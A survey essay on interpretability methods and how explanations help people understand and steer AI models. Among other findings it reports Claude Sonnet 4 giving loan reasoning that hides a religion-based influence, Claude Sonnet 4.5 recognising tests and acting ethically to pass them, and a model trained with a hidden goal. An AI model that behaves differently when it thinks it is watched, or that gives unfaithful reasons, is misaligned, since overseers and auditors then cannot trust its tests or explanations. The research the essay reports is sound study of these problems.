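# Whether explanation methods let humans communicate with and control AI models

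## What explanation methods produce and how they have been judged

An explanation method turns what a machine-learning model computes into something a person can read, such as a highlighted passage, a labelled internal signal or a written list of reasons. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that humans can understand. The field that develops these methods is called interpretability or explainable AI (XAI), and many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

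Doctors want explanations that show whether a diagnostic model relies on signs of disease or on a quirk of the scanner, regulators want to find discrimination, and engineers want to find faults to repair. More broadly, people hope explanations will let them communicate with models and control them, meaning get them to behave as intended. How well existing methods do this depends partly on what makes an explanation good, which researchers have never agreed on.

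### Networks, weights and hidden states

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its input, for example a loan application, is represented as a list of numbers *x*. The first layer multiplies *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds constants *b*, and applies a simple nonlinear function *f* to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a new list, *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), which the next layer processes in the same way with its own weights. The last layer's numbers are the output, such as a probability of approval. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to move the output toward the desired one. The weights, often billions of them in a language model, are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer, and they stay fixed once training ends.

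A hidden state is the list *h* that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. The hidden states change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. Language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time, have more complex layers that also mix in information from earlier words. They hold a hidden state at every layer for every word or fragment, and each one is typically thousands of numbers long.

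Developers can inspect all of this. In principle, a clerk could correctly work out any of the network's decisions by hand from its weights and still have no idea why the model turns people down. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) similarly argues that the exact computation is a complete program of the network's behaviour, yet researchers do not count having it as understanding.

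Deep networks are hard to interpret partly because of their scale and partly because of how they store what they learn. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes them as storing relationships between variables in non-obvious ways. A concept such as debt or income usually depends on a great many weights, and each weight contributes to many concepts. In Quanta Magazine's interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, discusses a remark by Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, that networks are already highly interpretable because anyone can look up every value in them. Kim answered that this suits computers, whereas people describe a picture to each other by saying that it shows a dog with puffy hair, not by reciting pixel values.

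### What each method gives its user

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to act as loan officers and approve or reject each of 2,500 synthetic applications containing financial and personal details. Suppose a model rejects an applicant and someone at the bank wants to know why.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. The bank might receive −0.42 for debt-to-income ratio, +0.18 for salary and 0.00 for religious affiliation. For text or images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the words or pixels. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, describes the aim as learning how the prediction would change if one feature went up or down. Kim disputes that the 0.00 shows the model ignored religion, though a user will naturally read it that way.

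A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from hidden states. To build one for religious affiliation, a researcher collects applications that mention an affiliation and others that do not, records the model's hidden state *h* for each, and fits a vector *w* and a constant *c* so that *w·h* + *c* is high when the application mentions an affiliation and low otherwise. The vector *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states. A cruder way to find a direction is the mean difference, the average hidden state with the concept present minus the average with it absent. Kim's tool, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses perhaps 20 examples of a concept to measure how sensitive the model's prediction is to that concept. It rejects any concept whose direction has the same effect as a random one.

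A direction gives the user a number, which can be hard to interpret. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports how strongly hidden states point along directions for job-related attributes, averaged separately over the candidates a model would hire and those it would reject. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the leadership reading is 41.98 for hired candidates and 41.78 for rejected ones. The experience readings are −30.21 and −30.11. Taken literally, these mean the model represented the rejected candidates as very slightly more experienced. But the "experience" direction may not track what a recruiter means by experience, and the readings alone are not enough to tell which is true.

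A probe requires someone to choose the concept beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns its own dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, …. It approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum, *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … plus a constant. Training pushes nearly all of the *a*'s to zero, so only a few dictionary entries, called features, are active at once. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label for it. The bank might see that a feature labelled "religious congregations" was active while the model read the application. The label is a guess about what the active cases have in common, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that a familiar word hides any differences between the model's concept and the human one. Their example is a single unit in a network that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" in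 2017 because it correlated reasonably well with sentiment.

Localisation looks for where in the network a piece of knowledge is stored. Suppose the model recalls that the applicant's employer is a state-owned railway. A researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with the employer's name garbled so that the recall fails. The researcher then copies hidden states from the normal run into the garbled one, a few at a time, to find which ones restore the recall. The result is a location, such as a middle layer at the last token of the employer's name.

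The last kind is the model's own words. A language model can write out its reasoning before it decides, which is called chain of thought, or justify the decision afterwards. The bank receives a paragraph of ordinary English, which makes this the easiest output to use. But the paragraph comes from the same network whose behaviour needs explaining, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it matches the computation behind the decision.

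### What counts as a good explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

The loan experiment shows that a model's written reasoning can be convincing without mentioning a factor that influenced its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval, and either explanation would satisfy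 a loan manager. Across the 2,500 applications, membership of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. Another language model wrote the sentences about religion, which may sometimes have changed more about the applicant than religion. The researchers tried to limit this problem by discarding 42% of their candidate concepts. For the other six models, they dropped religion from the list of hidden influences because the models' reasoning cited it too often.

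Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found that the correlation between bias in the written reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6. The reasoning therefore gives an auditor some information about the models' behaviour, but not enough to rely on. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, suspect that training on human approval is part of the cause, since it may reward explanations that sound right.

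An explanation can also be faithful but useless. A printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful and helps nobody at the bank. In a less extreme case, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current methods for tracing a computation through a network because they produce findings like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", when a developer looking for a bug needs something specific and legible. Murdoch and colleagues treat accuracy about what the model has learned and relevance to a particular audience as separate standards.

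Judging explanations by their plausibility can also mislead anyone auditing a model. If a method correctly reported that religion had swung a loan decision, a viewer might well dismiss the report as absurd. Nauta and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation can come from a bad explanation method or from a bad model that the method describes correctly, and the viewer can't tell which by looking at it.

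Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has an independent record of the model's "true" reasoning to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions. One is that models which always make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Another is that a model reasons alike on similar inputs when it gives similar outputs, so explanations should not jump about when the input barely changes. The remaining one, which they call the linearity assumption and do not endorse, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. It underlies the erasure tests for heat-maps. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability the model gives to its decision on the full input, and *r* the part that the explanation marks as important. Researchers then compute

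- comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*), which should be large, and
- sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone), which should be small.

In the loan case, this means deleting the debt ratio and checking whether the rejection weakens. But a loan form with a missing value is an unusual input, and the model may react to the gap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe it somewhere, and one can nearly always find a counterexample to any method.

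Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanations can predict what the model will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one, such as how much debt a loan applicant would have to pay off. A fair test needs a comparison group without explanations, since most people can guess many loan decisions from salary alone.

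The remaining standard is success at an end-task, the concrete job the explanation is supposed to help with. Doshi-Velez and Kim list finding errors, discovering new facts and reducing discrimination. Orgad and colleagues want this to become a core criterion for the whole field, with explanation methods tested against plain alternatives such as rewording the instructions to the model. Some researchers have already moved in this direction. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind networks' capabilities. One ambition was to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team in this area announced that it had turned from that ambition to measuring its progress on test problems.

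An explanation can help users do a task better without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every map misstates what the model relied on. Such a map may be good enough for a user who only needs to know when to double-check, but it would badly mislead a judge who reads it as the model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

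### Testing with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations by who takes part, and their three levels have become common reference points. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task, such as lawyers using a model's explanations to look for discrimination in loan cases. They recommend comparing the model's explanations with ones written by other people. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay participants and a simplified task, which costs less and allows larger samples. It includes the simulation tests and studies that ask people which of two explanations is better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also ask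 that the evaluation match the claim, so a claim that explanations help doctors should be tested with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to a doctor's task.

Few papers have met that demand. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run a human study. This is surely an undercount, since the search missed user studies that the title or abstract did not mention in the expected words. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five had tested with users, and one in three offered only hand-picked examples. The one-in-five figure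 is probably the better guide to papers that propose a method, and it is still low. Some of the human studies were also weak. Suh and colleagues report that 13 of the 128 did not give the number of participants and that many only asked people whether they found the output explainable, which measures plausibility.

In nearly all of these tests, the explanation goes only from the model to a person. Kim proposed a different goal in an invited talk at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The talk's abstract, ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, calls for a language that would let people work with AI systems and learn from them. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim described what humans can represent and what machines can represent as two partly overlapping regions, and said the language would be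 meant to enlarge the overlap.

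## The case for judging explanations by communication and control

Kim's picture of two partly overlapping regions reappears in the 2025 position paper by Hewitt and colleagues, who build a fuller argument on it. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and models that lack a shared vocabulary. Put as numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. People and models form different concepts.
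2. Understanding a model means getting its concepts across to people, and controlling it means getting human concepts across to the model. Both require conveying concepts across the gap.
3. So an explanation succeeds when someone can convey something useful with it.

Hewitt and colleagues state this success test only for neologisms, the new words they want to coin for human and machine concepts. Extending it to heatmaps, probes and every other method is fair, since they describe all of interpretability as a communication problem. But a reader could accept their case for new words and still want a different test for a heatmap.

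Hewitt and colleagues give an example of how the test would work. Suppose a new word means "good by the model's own standard", and people find that this standard matches theirs except on length. A user can then ask for an answer that is good by the model's standard but short, and anyone can check whether the answer is both good and short. This check doesn't require a record of the model's true reasoning, but it doesn't establish faithfulness either, and Hewitt and colleagues say that new words don't solve that problem.

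### Two overlapping sets of concepts

In their diagram, circle H holds the concepts people have, and circle M holds the concepts a model has. A concept can be a way of grouping things, a way of evaluating them, or a skill. The overlap, H ∩ M, holds the concepts that people and the model share. H − M holds concepts that only people have, and M − H holds concepts that only the model has. For example, a loan officer may distinguish applicants who were unlucky from those who were careless, while a model trained on repayment records may not. That concept would belong to H − M.

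Hewitt and colleagues' example of M − H comes from the second game of the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised expert players, and it went on to win the game. They suggest that the move came from a general pattern on the board that no human had thought of and that people still haven't worked out. This is a guess, because AlphaGo also searched through huge numbers of possible continuations, and such a search can produce surprising moves without any new concept. A later chess study, in which four grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero, is better evidence that M − H is not empty.

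Hewitt and colleagues also expect that concepts humans and models seem to share would differ on careful inspection. They may be right, but two loan officers can work together without meaning exactly the same thing by "reliable". The argument holds only if a model's concept differs from the human one by enough to spoil some task, such as predicting which applicants the model will reject.

Researchers have to decide how much detail to convey, which Hewitt and colleagues call the abstraction problem. The network's exact arithmetic is too detailed, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to help anyone control or trust the program. Ordinary words tend to fall between these extremes. English has no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table, because speakers would rarely use it, and it has very few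 words as general as "thing", because they convey so little. A good word for a machine concept should also be one its audience can learn. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not yet alone.

Confirmation bias makes this harder. Researchers like finding human-like structure in networks, so they are quick to apply a familiar label such as "safety" and slow to check whether it fits. Using a new word at least helps them remember that they don't yet know what they have found. Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing labels fit badly by asking why, if researchers had really found a model's concept of safety, safety-training teams weren't already using such discoveries. But a team might ignore a correct discovery because better training data cost less or worked better, so the lack of use is weak evidence that the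 label is wrong.

### Will larger models close the gap?

Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views, one of which is that the difference between people and models will disappear with scale. The argument is that the overlap between M and H has grown fast, as language models have gone from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing poems, code and emails. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model's output completely wrong. They add that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since by definition these systems can do things that people don't yet know how to do.

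The diagram supports part of this reply. M − H can grow at the same time as the overlap, so a bigger overlap doesn't show that M − H is shrinking. But superhuman performance is poor evidence of alien concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, yet it has no concept that a schoolchild lacks. A model might also outperform people because of its speed or memory.

Some evidence comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a common way of representing the world as they become more capable. To test it, researchers give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare the models' hidden states. One score counts how often items that are close neighbours in one model are also neighbours in the other. Another compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Both scores can rise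 just because a model is bigger, so researchers calibrate them against a baseline. With calibrated scores, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found little evidence that the overall pattern converges, but the agreement about neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) showed that the calibration can make the overall convergence disappear, so whether the overall pattern converges is still an open question. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend continues in newer models when the captions are clean and informative, but a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same kind.

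All of these comparisons are between models, and two networks trained on the same web pages could share a concept that no person has. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction that involves people: if brains share the common representation too, larger models should match recordings of brain activity better. Even a close match wouldn't show that a person could put the model's concept into words or use it. So the evidence doesn't show that scale will solve the problem, but it doesn't establish a permanent gap between human and model concepts either. Researchers will have to check for a gap one concept at a time.

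### Are ordinary words enough?

Another view is that people need no new words because they often extend their knowledge with longer descriptions, so researchers only need methods that put a model's concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but object that it would be long and would not combine well with other words. For example, English speakers can form "courthouse" and "houseboat" because they have the short word "house".

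The paper's title says that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary, but the reply shows only that doing so would be cumbersome. That can still be enough to prevent communication in practice. Two grandmasters, for example, would struggle to discuss a game if they had to explain what they meant by "fork" and "pin" every time.

More recent work gives some idea of how far plain English goes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in words and another copy to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. If *h* is the original hidden state, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average over many texts, their score is

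1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can carry most of the variation in a hidden state, but the missing part could contain exactly the concepts that English lacks. The score measures only how accurately the second network rebuilds the hidden state, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a reader interprets the text as that network does. Some of the descriptions were false. For instance, a description produced from a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers also replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description of a half-written couplet and pushed the model's hidden state in the corresponding direction. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

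The descriptions were still useful. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They didn't need new words to find the fault, which suggests that existing vocabulary is good enough for some end-tasks.

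### Complete maps and exact mechanisms

Other critics blame a lack of rigour. They think a complete map of a model's features and circuits (groups of connected parts that work together), including what each one does, would explain every decision the model makes. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this approach doesn't scale to large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't meaningfully understand it.

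Later work supports the point about scale. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, some of whose members had worked toward such maps, reports that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far off. Sparse autoencoders leave an approximation error that doesn't appear to be going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the disabled part did.

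The argument from the worm is weaker. Its wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but the critics want a map that also shows what each part does. Researchers can also rerun a neural network as often as they like and read every number in it, which biologists can't do with a worm.

The remaining view is that abstraction is a defect, and that the best explanation is an exact account of the mechanism that leaves out as little as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether such an account would stop at layers, single units, the code, the silicon, or the atoms in the silicon. Nobody wants an account in terms of atoms, so everyone accepts some abstraction. This is true, but a circuit diagram is an abstraction too, so this is no reason to prefer words to diagrams.

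They also object that exact accounts work in only one direction, because researchers use them to look for human concepts in machines. That seems hasty, since an engineer who knows the mechanism may be able to alter it, and an exact account could reveal a procedure that no human had thought of. Their stronger objection is that methods for dividing a network into components don't account for what people can understand, so the components may make no sense to anyone.

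### Other accounts of a good explanation

Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, also treats interpretability as two-way communication but asks more of an explanation. It must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person interpreting it, and effectively communicated. A clear and accurate finding about religious bias would still be badly communicated if it were buried on page 90 of an audit. Ayonrinde argues that mechanistic methods concentrate on faithfulness and neglect the other two requirements, and proposes teaching people new concepts drawn from the model's representations.

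Whether an explanation is understandable depends on the reader, so the same explanation can succeed with an engineer and fail with a loan officer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that shows users when to trust a model but misstates what the model relied on. This heatmap would pass Hewitt and colleagues' pure usefulness test but fail Ayonrinde's test.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains why unfaithful explanations might have to be rejected even when they are useful. False but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in a model. A test of usefulness can miss this, because an explanation may help with the hundred cases in the test and mislead on the next one, where the model's actual reasons matter.

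*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls intervention "a fundamental goal of interpretability", for two reasons. First, people often want explanations so that they can change a model, for example to remove a bias. Second, intervention tests whether an explanation is correct. If a researcher has labelled an internal feature "references to Paris", strengthening that feature should make the model mention Paris more often. If it doesn't, the label may be wrong.

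However, a failed intervention is hard to interpret. The label may be wrong, or it may be right and the researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer or so strongly that the text became incoherent. Bhalla and colleagues therefore score the output's coherence as well as the intervention's success. They also cite earlier work on a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that best predict a behaviour are not the ones that best change it. If that is common, a single test can't measure both understanding and control. In their own experiments, changing internal features often did worse than prompting the model.

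### Control without understanding

That result is a serious problem for Hewitt and colleagues' claim that understanding and control are often two sides of the same coin. Suppose an engineer halves a model's error rate by adding an odd phrase to a prompt, and nobody knows why it works. The engineer has gained control without understanding. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues themselves observe that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response. Someone who collected such words could steer a model quite well without sharing any concepts with it.

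The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes a more consequential example. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour (actions its developers would not want) had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the hidden states associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this with a highly incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model, and Google DeepMind's team concludes that researchers can do valuable work without deep understanding.

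The team also says a core difficulty in this kind of work is telling whether a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test or is a side effect of altering its hidden states. The steering result alone can't distinguish between the two. If side effects caused some of the bad behaviour, then 8% overstates the problem.

A stricter test of success would rule out phrases that work by luck. It would require the user to predict what a word or direction will do in a new combination, such as a request for an answer that is good in the model's sense but short. An engineer who doesn't know why a phrase works has no basis for predicting what it will do alongside a different instruction. This test would bring back some of what people ordinarily mean by understanding, but it would measure prediction as much as control.

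### Understanding without control

Astronomy presents the opposite difficulty, because an explanation there can succeed without giving anyone control. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that spot. His explanation was successful even though he could not have moved either planet.

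With AI too, an outside auditor may work out that a bank's model favours applicants from minority religions but be unable to change it. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights, while many of the most powerful models are proprietary. The auditor can still advise the bank to stop using the model. Orgad and colleagues allow for this by calling research actionable when it leads people to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. Retraining a model counts, and so does a doctor's decision to override one. This standard is broader than control and fits astronomy better, since sailors and calendar-makers acted on astronomical knowledge for centuries.

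The analogy with astronomy is limited because astronomers can't move planets and must test their theories by prediction, whereas a researcher with access to a model's weights can change a hidden state in seconds and see what happens. Skipping this test means giving up evidence that is easy to get, so a claim about such a model that no one has tested by intervention deserves more suspicion than a claim about Neptune.

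### Does interpretability serve control or science?

Researchers disagree about how far usefulness should guide the field. When Google DeepMind's team turned away from complete reverse-engineering in 2025, it proposed judging research by proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. It also advised trying the simplest methods first, including prompting. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and had measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt hidden states, though it was unclear how much a somewhat lower error mattered. The team learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

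At a workshop that winter, Bau answered the proposal with the story of Venetian glassmaking (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Orgad and colleagues summarise Bau's argument as a case for curiosity-driven research, because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They don't dispute this and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Google DeepMind's team also allows for curiosity, but aims for about two weeks of free exploration, after which researchers should look for a task that would test what they think they have learned.

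Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two ways to judge research, by understanding and by intervention. It argues that researchers who look inside a model take on extra work and then have to compete with easier methods that ignore the inside. Projects survive if they win that competition, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. Yogesh fears that "the metric moved" will become the only progress anyone recognises.

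Despite this risk, a proxy task can measure understanding. In one that Google DeepMind's team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Doing well at this task requires learning something about the model, although the colleagues might learn it by questioning the model rather than examining its internals.

Orgad and colleagues propose rating actionable research on two scales, how precisely it specifies an action and how well the evidence shows that the action helps. By their account, much of the field would score low. They report that for 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. The share may well be higher in the field at large, since these papers were submitted to a workshop on that theme.

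In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard closer to ordinary science. Claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*, and a researcher finds a single unit in the network that determines the choice. If every doctor in the training data was male and every male was a doctor, the unit could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model infers gender from profession, which would be a bias. Examples like the training data can't separate the two readings, so the researcher needs examples with female doctors and men with other jobs.

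Lee and colleagues say that many current claims about mechanisms fall short of their standard. In one case they describe, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. The standard would catch errors that a usefulness test might miss, such as a label that happens to work on the examples tested. It doesn't require that people outside the laboratory understand the claim, so a finding could meet it and still not help a loan officer.

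### Three questions for any method

Nobody has to settle these disputes before assessing a particular method. Three questions apply whichever side is right:

1. Can a person predict or learn something from it?
2. Can a person change the model with it?
3. Does it beat simply asking or testing the model?

The question about prediction calls for new cases, as in the simulation tests, and an explanation of Neptune's kind can pass it.

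Testing whether an explanation lets people change a model requires choosing a target beforehand and checking for damage elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a unit said to control the sentiment of a review. Altering it should change the review's tone without changing its facts or the model's performance on other tasks.

Researchers often haven't compared explanation methods with asking the model or testing it. Orgad and colleagues call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve." An explanation method can still do better than asking or testing if it reveals something nobody thought to ask about. Madsen and colleagues point out that tests for bias measure only the attributes someone chose to include. They cite a hospital that needed staff to type patient data into a computer and accepted only candidates with programming experience. A test for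 bias by sex or race might have missed that rule, but an explanation that listed "no programming experience" as a reason for rejection would have revealed it.

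## What can be concluded from feature attributions

If the bank's score of 0.00 for religious affiliation came from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods, it doesn't establish that religion made no difference to the decision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Unless the user knows more about the model, reasoning from the scores isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than guessing at random. Kim co-wrote the paper, and the result is part of the background to Kim's later proposals about communication.

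### Three ways to compute a score

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an applicant with features *x*, such as the probability of approval, and let *xⱼ* be one feature. The simplest score is the plain gradient:

gradientⱼ = ∂*f*/∂*xⱼ*, evaluated at *x*.

This is the slope of the output as feature *j* changes and the other features stay fixed. It describes only very small changes. The slope may be different further away, so we can't infer from it what a large raise in salary would do.

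SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, compares the applicant with a baseline, usually examples from the training data. It takes a baseline example *X* and switches its features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the output changes when feature *j* switches. That change can depend on which features have switched already, so SHAP averages over every possible order, and then over baseline examples:

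*φⱼ* = average over *X* of Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *j* switched) − *f*(only *S* switched) ].

Here *p* is the number of features, and *S* runs over all sets of features that leave out *j*. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

Suppose a model uses two features, debt and salary, and gives the baseline applicant a 0.50 chance of approval. Switching only the debt gives 0.20, switching only the salary gives 0.60, and switching both gives 0.40. Debt changes the output by −0.30 if it switches first and by −0.20 if it switches second, so its score is the average, −0.25. Salary changes the output by +0.10 if it switches first and by +0.20 if it switches second, so its score is +0.15.

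Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the applicant, and adds up the slopes along the way:

*φⱼ* = (*xⱼ* − *x*′*ⱼ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xⱼ*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*.

The baseline is usually a single input, such as a black image or a row of zeros, though one can also average over many.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are often favoured because they satisfy completeness and linearity (for Integrated Gradients, the model must be reasonably smooth). Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average baseline output. In the example, −0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 − 0.50. The gradient does not satisfy completeness. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

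*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* argues for completeness. Each score has a tangible meaning as a contribution to the change from the baseline, and a user can interpret it without looking at other cases.

A feature's SHAP score is its contribution to the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction, not the effect of changing the feature. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to the chance of approval for every extra $10,000 of salary, and the average salary is $50,000. An applicant who earns $30,000 gets a SHAP score of −0.10 for salary, because the low salary lowers their chance of approval by ten percentage points compared with the average. A raise would increase that chance, so it is a mistake to read the minus sign as meaning that a raise would hurt.

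### Different models with the same score

In that linear model, a user who knows the baseline can still work out the right answer from the score, but with a more flexible model this can be impossible. For example, a model might have a single feature, with an input of 0.1 and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its graph joins the points (−1, 0.2), (−0.1, −0.2), (0.3, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) with straight lines.

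Each of the three lines runs between 0.2 and −0.2, so the output averages 0 along each line and over the whole baseline. The input 0.1 is halfway along the middle line, where the output is also 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output minus the baseline average, which is 0 − 0 = 0.

Turning the graph upside down leaves both the output at 0.1 and the average at 0, so the score is still 0. A model that always outputs 0 also gets this score. But near the input, the original model's output rises, the upside-down model's falls, and the constant model's stays flat.

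The reverse can happen too. Moving the right-hand end of the original model from (1, −0.2) up to (1, 1.8) raises the baseline average to 0.35 and lowers the score to −0.35, although the model is unchanged within 0.2 of the input.

| Model | SHAP or Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 0.1 | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| Upside down | 0 | −1 | Output falls |
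| Constant | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Original with raised end | −0.35 | 1 | Output rises |

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user as running a statistical test between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near *x*. For example, the first might be that the output doesn't depend on feature *j*, and the second that it rises with feature *j*. The user decides whether to reject the first hypothesis by applying a rule to the scores alone. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst-case probabilities over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

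The theorem is that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and randomly rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. This already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better performance.

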